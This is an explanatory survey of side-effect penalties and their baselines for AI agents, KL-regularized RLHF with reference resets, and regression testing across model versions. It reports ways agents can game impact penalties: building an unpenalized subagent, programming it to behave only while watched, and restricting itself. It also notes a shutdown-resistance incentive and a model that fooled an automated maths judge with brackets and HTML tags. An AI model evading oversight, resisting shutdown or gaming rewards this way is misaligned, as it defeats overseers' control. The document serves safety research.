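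Let yₜ be the state the world would end in if the agent acted until step t and then did nothing for the rest of the run. Then y₀ is the inaction baseline at the end of the run, and yₙ is the actual final state. With a rollout to the end of the run, the penalty at step t measures the distance between yₜ₋₁ and yₜ, so the penalties add up to the length of a path from y₀ to yₙ. If nothing happens by chance, the triangle inequality applies again, and this length is at least the displacement from y₀ to yₙ, which is the final deviation from the inaction baseline.

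In the door example, the vase is whole in y₀ and broken in y₁. If the agent walks on, the vase is also broken in y₂, and path length and displacement are both one vase. If it closes the door, the vase is whole in y₂ and displacement falls to zero, but path length is still at least one vase. The agent is penalized for path length, so preventing the damage does not reduce its penalty.

### Good and bad offsetting

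If the stepwise penalty kept the sign of each change, so that repairs lowered the agent's total penalty, the result would be the plain inaction baseline, because a signed sum depends only on where the agent ends up. A reduction that made it worth closing the door would also make it worth putting a rescued vase back on the belt.

Krakovna describes this as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt are both offsetting, since each undoes something the agent did earlier. She thinks the task determines whether offsetting is desirable. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, and nobody wanted the wind to come in, but it took the vase off the belt to save it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while the plain inaction baseline can encourage both. A starting-state baseline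 avoids the tradeoff but encourages the agent to take sushi away from people.

She prefers to solve this with the plain inaction baseline and the kind of reward suggested for the Vase world, which the agent gets only while the task stays done. If the agent got one point for every step in which the vase was safe, and lost βd for every step in which the world differed from the baseline, it would keep the vase safe as long as βd was less than 1.

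Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans make three objections to this in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). A reward large enough to outweigh the penalty may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward bit by bit as it works. An agent that still earns reward after finishing the task also has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection seems the most serious, since a measure meant to improve safety would create a new safety problem.

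Where designers can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The comparison world then starts from the current state, and the agent does nothing in it. In the vase world, the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its points. The new comparison world has a safe vase in it, so the agent has nothing left to offset. In the door example, the agent earns its reward only at the store. Until then, the baseline is still the house as the agent found it, so closing the door is worthwhile.

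This is a form of re-anchoring in which the designer decides the trigger in advance. It works only if rewards are rare, because an agent that earned a reward at every step would restart the baseline at every step, making it the stepwise baseline again. Krakovna also keeps inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the run. Without them, an agent could set damage in motion, collect a reward, and have the damage become part of the new baseline.

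Lindner and colleagues prefer to separate the two kinds of offsetting directly. If the designer has a causal graph of the task, the baseline could stop the agent from undoing the effects of reaching the goal but let it undo everything else. They propose this only for tasks with a definite goal and leave other tasks as an open problem.

The stepwise baseline does have a practical advantage, because computing it requires only the previous state, while the plain inaction baseline also depends on how long the agent has been running. Krakovna suggests picking one state at random from the do-nothing future and using it throughout, or penalizing the agent once at the start by comparing its whole planned future with the do-nothing one. The single penalty would need a full model of the world, whereas a rollout needs only a model of what happens when the agent waits.

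In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend the plain inaction baseline and build a reward on it. For each possible future task, the agent earns γ raised to the number of steps the task would take from the agent's actual state or from the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing, whichever number is larger. The agent therefore earns nothing extra for making a task quicker than it would have been under inaction. They prove that, in an environment without randomness, no behavior can earn more of this reward than doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

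In the four grids small enough for exact calculation, the agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per episode, compared with 0.64 times without the baseline. But none of these grids contains a delayed effect like the open door, or a rescued vase that the agent could put back, so the case for the plain inaction baseline over the stepwise one rests on the argument alone.

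### Building another agent

Stuart Armstrong found a different loophole, which he described most fully in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, so an agent could build a second agent and then do nothing while the second one did the work.

His example is a grid with two buttons. The agent earns a reward when any robot presses the blue button. The red button serves only to define the penalty, which depends on how quickly the agent itself could get there. Parts for a second robot lie next to the agent. Without rollouts, it can proceed as follows:

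1. The agent assembles the robot but leaves off its legs. The agent's own route to the red button is as short as before, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the robot to do nothing for two turns and whatever it likes after that. The route is still the same.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the robot on. Because of the two idle turns, the robot can't get in the agent's way, so the penalty is still zero.
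4. The agent does nothing from then on and never pays a penalty. The robot is free to do anything.

In reply to an earlier post in the series, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna argued in the comments that without rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses all delayed effects, and subagents are one example. With rollouts, the penalty for creating the robot reflects what the robot would do while the agent did nothing. If the penalty counted presses of the red button by anyone, and the robot was going to press it, the agent would be penalized when it created the robot. The agent could avoid the penalty only by building robots that achieve none of the goals it uses, and designers could choose goals that make this impossible. One such goal would be reaching any state other than the one before the robot existed.

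Armstrong agreed that rollouts make a difference, because they effectively turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the robot does. But he thought a gap remained, since the penalty restricts what the agent is able to do, but only what the robot actually does. In his original example, the designers also want to stop the agent from gaining the power to teleport. The robot can gain that power without penalty as long as it leaves the red button alone.

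The same gap appears in a version with two corridors. The short corridor passes close to the red button and would increase the agent's ability to press it, so the agent has to take the long one. The robot can take the short corridor because the agent's own distance from the button never changes.

Armstrong also pointed out that the agent might build the robot even if doing so is penalized. Designers will set the penalty low enough for the agent to do something useful, and at that level building a robot might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job. Krakovna accepted that this was the right comparison. She also acknowledged a flaw in the rollouts that could make a subagent attractive. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so every turn of the wheel changes the predicted future and can bring a new penalty. An inaction baseline would not add these penalties,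 so the agent might gain by switching to one, and building a subagent in effect makes that switch. She called this a general problem with rollouts that needed fixing.

They also disagreed about whether designers would have to define a subagent. To penalize the agent for everything its robot *could* do, a designer would first need to say what counts as a robot. Armstrong asked how the rule would treat a boulder that the agent had set rolling past the red button, and he doubted that anyone could define the boundary. Krakovna answered that her proposal didn't need a definition, because the designer only has to recognize the state before the robot existed.

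Armstrong then tried to get around the rollouts themselves. The agent could program the robot to behave well while the agent followed the policy assumed in the rollout, and to act without restriction otherwise. Krakovna found an early version hard to follow and asked for a worked example in the grid. In the later, illustrated post, Armstrong accepts that the trick fails when the rollout assumes that the agent does nothing, because the agent really is doing nothing and the robot can't tell the difference.

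The remaining objection is narrower than the original one. With inaction rollouts, a subagent weakens penalties on gaining power but leaves penalties on losing abilities mostly intact. By Armstrong's own account, this hurts attainable utility much more than relative reachability. It is still a real problem for attainable utility, because limiting power was a large part of its purpose. A comment under the illustrated post explains that this is hard to fix because the penalty doesn't distinguish a subagent from a person, so an agent penalized for what others could achieve might try to stop people from becoming too capable.

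In 2025, Nayebi proposed a rule that any subagent an agent creates must inherit the same five objectives, word for word. This rule closes Armstrong's loophole if it is enforced. But Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a subagent rewritten by an attacker will ever misbehave, although checking its behavior over a limited number of steps is feasible.

Nayebi's design also includes a stepwise rule against gradual loss of human control. The rule uses a meter that runs from 0 to 1, and no action may raise the meter's expected value above what doing nothing would give. Random noise can still push the meter up. Nayebi bounds the chance that it passes a level λ within T steps at exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9, the bound is 67% over one step and 99.6% over a hundred, so it guarantees almost nothing over a long run. The bound allows for noise that could move the meter across its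 whole range in a single step, and it could be tighter if the noise were smaller.

### Agents that tie their own hands

Armstrong also objects, in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (July 2020), that impact penalties can make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. An agent has inconsistent preferences if it would give something up now to restrict what it can do later. Others can exploit such an agent because it will give things up for restrictions that bring it no real benefit.

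The example again has two buttons. The blue one is eight moves away and gives a reward of r. The red one is seven moves away. The agent receives a penalty of p times any change in γᵐ, where m is the number of moves it needs to reach the red button. The short route to the blue button comes within three squares of the red one and then moves away again, for a total penalty of 2p(γ³ − γ⁷). The long route takes 46 moves and has a total penalty of 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

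Suppose the agent can block its own movement south for the next n turns without using a turn. The red button lies to the south, so the agent would then need n + 3 turns to reach it. It receives a single penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). It then takes the short route without further penalty, because wherever it walks, it still has to wait for the block to end. With r = 2, p = 1, γ = 0.9 and a block of 31 turns, the plans compare as follows.

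| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Long route | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block, then short route | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The agent does best by giving up a move it did not plan to make. When γ is close to 1, a block of 31 turns would lose more than it saved, but a block of 12 turns is better than the short route for any γ below 1.

Choosing another baseline doesn't solve this. With the starting-state or plain inaction baseline, the agent is penalized whenever its distance from the red button differs from seven moves, so it would gain by making sure it could never reach it in fewer than seven. Armstrong traced the problem to the deviation measure, because attainable utility and similar measures depend on what the agent could do. A penalty based only on the state of the world, such as the number of unbroken vases, would give the agent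 no reason to restrict itself.

Whether the agent counts as "inconsistent" depends partly on notation. If the description of the world includes the agent's inability to go south, then the penalty is an ordinary reward function and the agent is consistent. Armstrong acknowledged this, but the agent would still make itself unable to go south, so its behavior is the same. The subagent objection has the same source, since in both cases the agent lowers its penalty by limiting what it could do itself without limiting what gets done.

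### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that doing nothing, which every version of the inaction baseline uses for comparison, is often not a sensible choice. A cleaning robot can safely stop, but if a car's driver does nothing on a highway, the car will probably crash. The stepwise baseline handles this especially badly because a crash is always imminent in its comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that an agent driving on a winding road isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help, because an agent may take over a car that is already moving.

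Rollouts have a similar weakness. If an agent jumps, a rollout in which it does nothing after leaving the ground predicts a fall, even though the agent would really prepare for its landing and stay upright. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting the agent's future under another policy, such as the one it is following.

Another worry is that small changes can have large effects. If an agent's every movement alters next month's weather, any action leads to a world very different from the one where it does nothing. A heavy penalty would therefore stop the agent from acting, while a light one might let it cause a hurricane, because the measure can't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. A suggestion that goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without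 the agent's actions, so that chance disturbances average out.

Lindner and colleagues say that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even when that is bad, because it is meant to filter out events the agent didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, from November 2026, describes the side-effects research in Krakovna's terms, with the baseline as a reference point for impact and not a standard of performance. Their definition is coherent, but it doesn't solve the problem in the driving example. If the default is a crash, almost anything the driver does will look harmless by comparison.

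The 2026 paper also describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. For a car, handing over the wheel is a much better default than letting go of it, provided someone is there to take it.

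## Keeping a language model near a reference during training

Developers use a similar penalty when they train language models, but it limits changes to the model itself. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that the reward model scores highly.

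The reward model learns from answers written by an early version of the language model, so its scores are most reliable for answers like those. As the language model changes, it produces answers that the reward model scores wrongly, and training reinforces the ones with inflated scores. Automated judges have the same weakness. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models on school maths problems, with another language model scoring the answers. The judge had the correct solution, but one model still learned to fool it with extra brackets and HTML tags. A larger model got 37.5% of the test problems right before training and 1.9% afterwards. With a penalty for departing from the starting model, it got 55.5% right after training.

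### The penalty

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, π, and the model they compare it with the *reference policy*, π_ref. The probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x is π(y|x). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to find the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers, and β is the weight of the penalty. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is

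KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The sum is over all possible answers, and the logarithm is natural. If the reference gives each of two answers half the time and the policy gives the first one 73% of the time, the divergence is 0.73 · log(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 · log(0.27/0.5), or about 0.11. The divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to each answer.

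Swapping the two models changes the result. If the policy stops giving the second answer altogether, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is only log 2, or 0.69, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite, because the policy never gives an answer that the reference gives half the time. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), therefore does little to prevent the loss of good answers. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a model trained on competition maths that dropped valid lines of reasoning and performed worse despite the penalty.

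The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer the reference never gives keeps zero probability however high its reward. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference and earns one point more than every other answer. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which brings its probability to about 2%. With β = 0.05, its probability rises to about 99.8%.

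Developers often compress a large model into a small one and then use the small one as the reference for RLHF. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) shows that compression tends to remove rare behaviors, and that the penalty for moving away from the reference then makes them very hard to recover, even when the reward favors them. In tests with a family of small language models, Cha and Cho got better results by training the large model on preferences first and compressing it afterwards.

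### Starting model or previous version

RLHF usually uses a fixed reference, the model as it was when this stage of training began. Cha and Cho point out that other reinforcement learning usually compares each policy with the one just before it. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two as separate lines of work, one penalizing distance from a baseline policy and the other limiting the change between successive policies.

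The best-known stepwise method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It collects a batch of answers, updates the policy, and compares each answer's new probability with its probability before the update. Once a good answer has become, say, 1.2 times as likely, PPO stops rewarding further increases. This keeps any one update from going too far on the evidence of one batch. It doesn't limit the total change, because an answer that starts at 1% and becomes 1.2 times as likely in each of twenty updates ends at about 38%. RLHF therefore often uses PPO to limit each update and a KL penalty to limit the total change.

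KL divergence makes gradual change especially easy to miss, because for small steps it grows with the square of the step. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means δ apart, it is

KL = δ² / (2σ²)

With a variance of 1, shifting the mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005, and the divergences of twenty such shifts in the same direction add up to 0.1. But the mean has moved by 2.0 in total, so the divergence between the first and last distributions is 2²/2 = 2.0. The sum of the steps is too small by a factor of twenty, as it was with squared difference. For n equal steps, it is too small by a factor of n.

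If each shift is equally likely to go up or down, the expected squared distance from the start is 20 × 0.1², or 0.2, and the expected divergence is 0.1, the same as the sum of the per-step divergences. Adding up KL therefore works on average for random drift. But training on a reward is meant to push the model steadily in one direction, so the sum will usually be too low.

Measuring each increase from the starting model avoids this error, though the limit still loosens over time. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) proves that each update in its method can add at most r_max/λ to the divergence from the starting model, where r_max is the largest possible reward and λ is the penalty weight.

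### Replacing the reference

A fixed reference hinders long training runs because the penalty grows as the model improves. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 expected the policy to move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, so they periodically replaced the reference with the latest policy (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). This is a *reference reset*, a form of re-anchoring.

If every round of training between resets converges fully, the effect is easy to work out. With penalty weight b, the first round turns the original policy π₀ into

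π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/b)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", which leaves out Z. The second round uses π₁ as its reference, so

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/b) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/b)

Each further round multiplies by exp(r/b) again. After n rounds,

πₙ ∝ π₀ · exp(nr/b) = π₀ · exp(r/(b/n))

This is the solution for a single round from the original with weight b/n. Suppose two answers start equally likely, the better one scores one point higher, and b = 1.

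| Round | Probability of the better answer | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.067 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.031 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.012 | 0.603 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.005 | 0.653 |

The five divergences from the latest reference add up to 0.23, about a third of the final divergence from the original. If training continued, the policy would eventually give only the higher-scoring answer, as it would without a penalty. If the reward model had scored the wrong answer higher, the policy would give that answer more than 99% of the time after five rounds.

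By this reasoning, resets are a roundabout way of weakening the penalty, and a smaller β from the beginning should work just as well.

### Resets against a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by training models to summarize Reddit posts. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment. It labelled the examples for a smaller reward model, which supplied the reward during training, and it scored the finished summaries. This let the researchers compare the score that training was raising with the score they cared about. They reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the large reward model scored a trained model's summary higher than the dataset's own.

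| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models. On Pythia 1B, resets did better than every fixed weight the researchers tried. In one comparison, they used a weight of 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without, which should be equivalent after five rounds. After 1,200 steps, the small reward model scored the two models similarly, but the large reward model scored the one with resets much higher.

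They also kept the original reference and lowered the weight in stages, to b/2 in the second round, b/3 in the third, and so on. If training converged fully, this would give the same policy at the end of every round as resetting the reference. It worked better than a constant weight but not as well as resets. The formula can't explain why resets did better, so the reason must lie in how training arrives at the policy.

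Ackermann and colleagues base their explanation on "flat" regions, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly affect its reward. They argue that a narrow peak in the reward is more likely to be an error in the reward model than a real improvement. In their runs, the reward rose quickly after each reset and then levelled off. If training continued past that point, the model moved into a flatter region, and the small reward model also became more accurate on the answers the model was producing. The next round then started from that region and penalized the model for moving away from it, whereas gradually lowering the penalty's weight doesn't keep the model near a good region it has just found.

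The measurements fit this account, but the supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits text well. Resets also need many more training steps. On a set of general instructions, they scored half a point higher than a fixed reference for the smallest model, but half a point and 3.6 points lower for two larger ones. The researchers repeated the experiment on the middle-sized model with two other reward models, and resets beat the fixed reference only with the most accurate of the three reward models. Penalizing sharp peaks directly, without a reference model, beat both methods for all three model sizes.

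Earlier work had also moved the reference point. Elastic Resets, from 2023, periodically returned the model to a running average of its own recent parameters. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, by Gorbatovski and colleagues, updated the reference in direct preference optimization, which learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. When Ackermann and colleagues tried this on the summarization task, win rates changed by less than two points in either direction. They suspect that resets help little with this method because it has no separate reward model with false peaks to avoid.

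*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, which applies even if the reward is perfect. The paper constructs a case where the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training with a fixed reference, or with none, first shifts probability toward answers that are good but not the best. The model then almost never produces the best answer, so training has little chance to reinforce it. The average reward rises while this happens and then stalls.

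A penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse also keeps the model too close to where it started to reach the best answer. Resets get around this by applying a strong penalty repeatedly. If ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, the number of steps in this case grows exponentially with 1/√ε under a fixed reference, and at most roughly as 1/ε³ with resets. The proof covers simplified models and assumes the reward is correct. If the reward is flawed, reaching the highest score faster could also mean reaching a bad policy faster.

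### Reasoning models and training without a penalty

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. This makes the reward harder to exploit, so the case for a penalty is weaker, and some developers have dropped it. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without a penalty and Kimi K2 among those trained with one. In their own tests with a rule-based reward, the smaller maths model scored 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it, while the larger one scored about the same either way. The smaller model's loss is modest compared with the collapse to 1.9% under the automated judge, but a developer with a reliable reward has little reason to accept it.

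*CARE-RFT* (2026) found something similar on the MATH benchmark, where training without the penalty brought larger gains. But without the penalty, the model also became less factually accurate, and its confidence matched how often it was right less closely. The penalty prevented both losses, which a maths score would not have shown.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used a method called ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The long training run kept a KL penalty but gave it a very small weight, β = 0.0001. Even at that weight, the penalty could dominate the objective and shrink the updates. When the team simply extended the first run, scores on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. The team then replaced the reference, cleared the optimizer's stored state and resumed training, and the scores recovered. The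 final model gained 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The gain on puzzles came partly from learning to give answers in the required format.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from changing the reference, because every reset also cleared the optimizer, and the team used some of the restarts to add data, change the reward or sample more answers. Ackermann and colleagues also dispute NVIDIA's explanation, arguing that if the size of the penalty were the problem, a smaller weight would solve it. But their evidence comes from summarization with a learned reward, so each explanation could be right for the tasks it came from.

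Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, compared fixed and reset references more cleanly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 8,000 updates with a new method. It averaged 32.96% on five maths benchmarks with a fixed reference and 46.58% with a reference reset every 160 updates. The resets divided training into fifty rounds, each with a penalty weight of 0.01. If each round converged, this would be equivalent to a single round with a weight of 0.0002, so some of the gain may come from a weaker effective penalty. GRPO, an older method, scored 42.64% with a fixed reference, so fixing the reference does not always reduce performance this much.

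Another way to avoid penalizing improvement is to change the deviation measure. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the original model as the reference but compares only the two models' correct answers. If the original is right 40% of the time and the new model 90%, the penalty is zero as long as the new model's correct answers are distributed in the same way as the original's. The penalty rises if the new model stops using one of the original's ways of solving a problem. The method works only where answers can be checked for correctness.

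### Distance from the original and forgetting

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between the original model and the new one, measured only on the new task, predicts how much worse the model gets. A developer could use it to estimate this without testing every old skill, which is impossible for a general-purpose model.

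One study compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. It used a 3-billion-parameter language model, trained on maths, science questions and tool use, and a larger robot-control model, trained to pick up a can. When both methods had reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning had reduced performance on the old tasks much less, even without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so it tends to strengthen answers the model already gives. Supervised examples can pull the model toward answers it would hardly ever have given.

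To separate the effect of distance from that of the training method, researchers trained a small network to recognize digits and clothing, then trained it further only on whether digits were odd or even. Divergence from the original network accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far its parameters had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. A network trained on supervised labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on distance from the original network than on the training method.

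The relationship was looser in the language models, where divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation, and some models with larger divergences forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger divergence on a new task harms old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Divergence is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace tests of the skills a developer wants to keep.

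Resets make this warning sign easy to miss, because the divergence from the latest reference drops to zero at each one, however far the model has moved from the original. Ackermann and colleagues avoided the problem by training against the moving reference while still reporting divergence from the initial model. NVIDIA's headline gains are little evidence for or against forgetting, since they all come from the kinds of task the model was trained on.

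A developer could also put both references into the penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution for a penalty split among several references. The ideal policy is a weighted geometric mean of the references, multiplied by exp(r/b) and rescaled. Suppose a share a of the penalty goes to the original model and the rest to the latest one. If sₜ is the total multiplier on the reward after t rounds, so that πₜ ∝ π₀ · exp(sₜr), then

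sₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) · sₜ + 1/b

With a = 0, this is an ordinary reset, and s grows by 1/b every round without limit. With any larger share, s levels off at 1/(ab), the value a single round from the original would give at weight ab. In the example with two answers, an even split would make the better answer's probability level off at 88%, however many times the developer reset the other reference. The original model would then still limit the total change, but it would also limit improvement.

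## Checking new versions of a deployed model

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves during training, but it can't show whether the finished model still does its job. Developers and their customers test this with a *regression check*. They keep a fixed set of inputs, run the old and new versions on it, and compare the scores. If the new version scores more than a set margin below the old one, they don't release it.

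*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a check for companies that build on someone else's model. The company picks a small set of test cases from its core tasks and past failures and freezes the set. The tests run automatically whenever the provider changes the model, someone edits the prompt templates, or the company makes a major update to the documents the system draws on. The company looks for faults such as new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data, and doesn't require the new answers to match the old ones word for word.

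Even when the test questions stay the same, the reference can change, because the old scores may come from a different version each time. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, describes testing each new version against its predecessor as standard practice, which makes the reference stepwise. Customers often have no alternative. Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* that providers retire old models on a published schedule, and customers must move to a newer one or lose access. A company that started with the first version may be unable to run it three versions later.

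### What an unchanged average hides

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Each new release breaks another 20 of those 800 answers and fixes another 20 of the 200 that were originally wrong. The score stays at 800, so every release passes. After ten releases, 200 of the original 800 correct answers are wrong, and a customer whose product relied on those 200 has lost all of them.

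A *negative flip* is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of items the old version got right. In the example, the rate is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%, between each release and the one before, but 200 out of 800, or 25%, between the original and the tenth release. A developer who allowed a rate of up to 3% between successive versions would approve all ten releases.

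This example is a worst case, because no release repairs an earlier loss. Suppose instead that each release breaks 20 correct answers at random and fixes 20 wrong ones at random, including some that earlier releases broke. After ten releases, about 118 of the original 800 would be wrong, and the number would level off at about 160 over many more releases.

Xu and Wu measured the effects of real updates by running 900 public test items 50 times each on three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in July and August 2026. They counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. When they repeated the procedure with shuffled version labels 1,000 times, they found no changed items. The table gives the change in average score, in points, followed by the share of items that got worse.

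| Test | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3; 5.0% worse | +1.4; 4.4% worse | +3.8; 4.8% worse |
| Omni-MATH hard (olympiad maths) | +7.3; 6.0% worse | −4.1; 15.0% worse | +3.2; 5.0% worse |
| IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9; 8.3% worse | −3.9; 13.3% worse | −2.0; 13.3% worse |

In every comparison, some items improved and others got worse, whichever way the average moved. But the loss across both updates was smaller than the sum of the losses from each. On the maths problems, 6% got worse in the first update and 15% in the second, but only 5% were worse on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.4, so many of the problems the second update broke must have been ones the first had fixed. On IFBench, the two updates' losses sum to 21.6%, compared with 13.3% in the direct comparison. These updates look more like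 the random example than the worst case, although two updates are too few to tell what would happen over ten.

Comparing the new model with a different older version can also reverse the decision. On olympiad maths, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 4.1 points lower than GPT-5.5 but 3.2 points higher than GPT-5.4. A customer who uses the model for this work might therefore refuse it if they already have GPT-5.5, but accept it if they are still on GPT-5.4.

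Finding changes on individual questions takes repeated runs. Cacioli collected ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from two pairs of small open models. Llama 3.1 did better than Llama 3 on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3%, which resulted in a score 1.6 points higher. A check that used one answer per question missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

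Kaplan cites a 2023 study in which the same version of a GPT model, asked the same thing twice, gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At 7%, a developer who put 1,000 questions to an unchanged model twice would see about 70 answers change, compared with only 40 for each release in the worst-case example.

### One jump or a slow build-up

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?", a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, first drew wide attention to changes between versions. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and many readers took this as proof that the model was getting worse.

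Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study treated a change in behavior as a loss of ability. In the first version of the study, every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would seem to lose an ability it might never have had. The newer GPT-4 also put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted this as code that didn't run.

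On newer tests too, a drop in score can come mostly from changes in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 3.9 points on IFBench shrinks to 0.04 points if the scoring program ignores small differences in formatting. The model had become worse only at following the exact format. But a customer whose software can't read the new format still has a broken product, so it makes sense to report both scores.

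Two versions are too few to tell a sudden jump from a trend. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed four lines of open chat models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, through three generations each. They gave all twelve models the same 200 items from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, and averaged the scores over three prompt wordings. Four of the twenty resulting series, in percent, show how differently scores can change across generations.

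| Line and test | First | Second | Third | Adjacent changes | First to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi, toxic text | 47.3 | 56.8 | 69.8 | +9.5, +13.0 | +22.5 |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 44.8 | 35.2 | 29.7 | −9.6, −5.5 | −15.1 |
| Gemma, social bias | 31.7 | 30.3 | 65.0 | −1.4, +34.7 | +33.3 |
| Qwen, social bias | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 | +24.3, −22.0 | +2.3 |

Yi's gain on toxic text and Gemma's loss on truthfulness built up over both updates. Gemma's gain on social bias came in one update, while Qwen gained and then lost almost as much. Comparing only the first and last Qwen models would have shown little change.

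Across all twenty series, the average adjacent change was 8.0 points, compared with about 2.2 points expected from sampling noise alone. The average first-to-last change, calculated from the published scores, was 10.8 points. It would have been 16.0 if the two changes in each series had always gone in the same direction, but they did so in nine series and went in opposite directions in the other eleven. Two unrelated changes of this size would typically add up to about 11 points, so the scores seem to have moved more like a random walk than a steady drift.

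These results come from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests were adapted versions of the originals. Some model lines also changed size between generations. Fan and colleagues therefore don't extend the figures to larger or closed models, or try to explain what caused each change.

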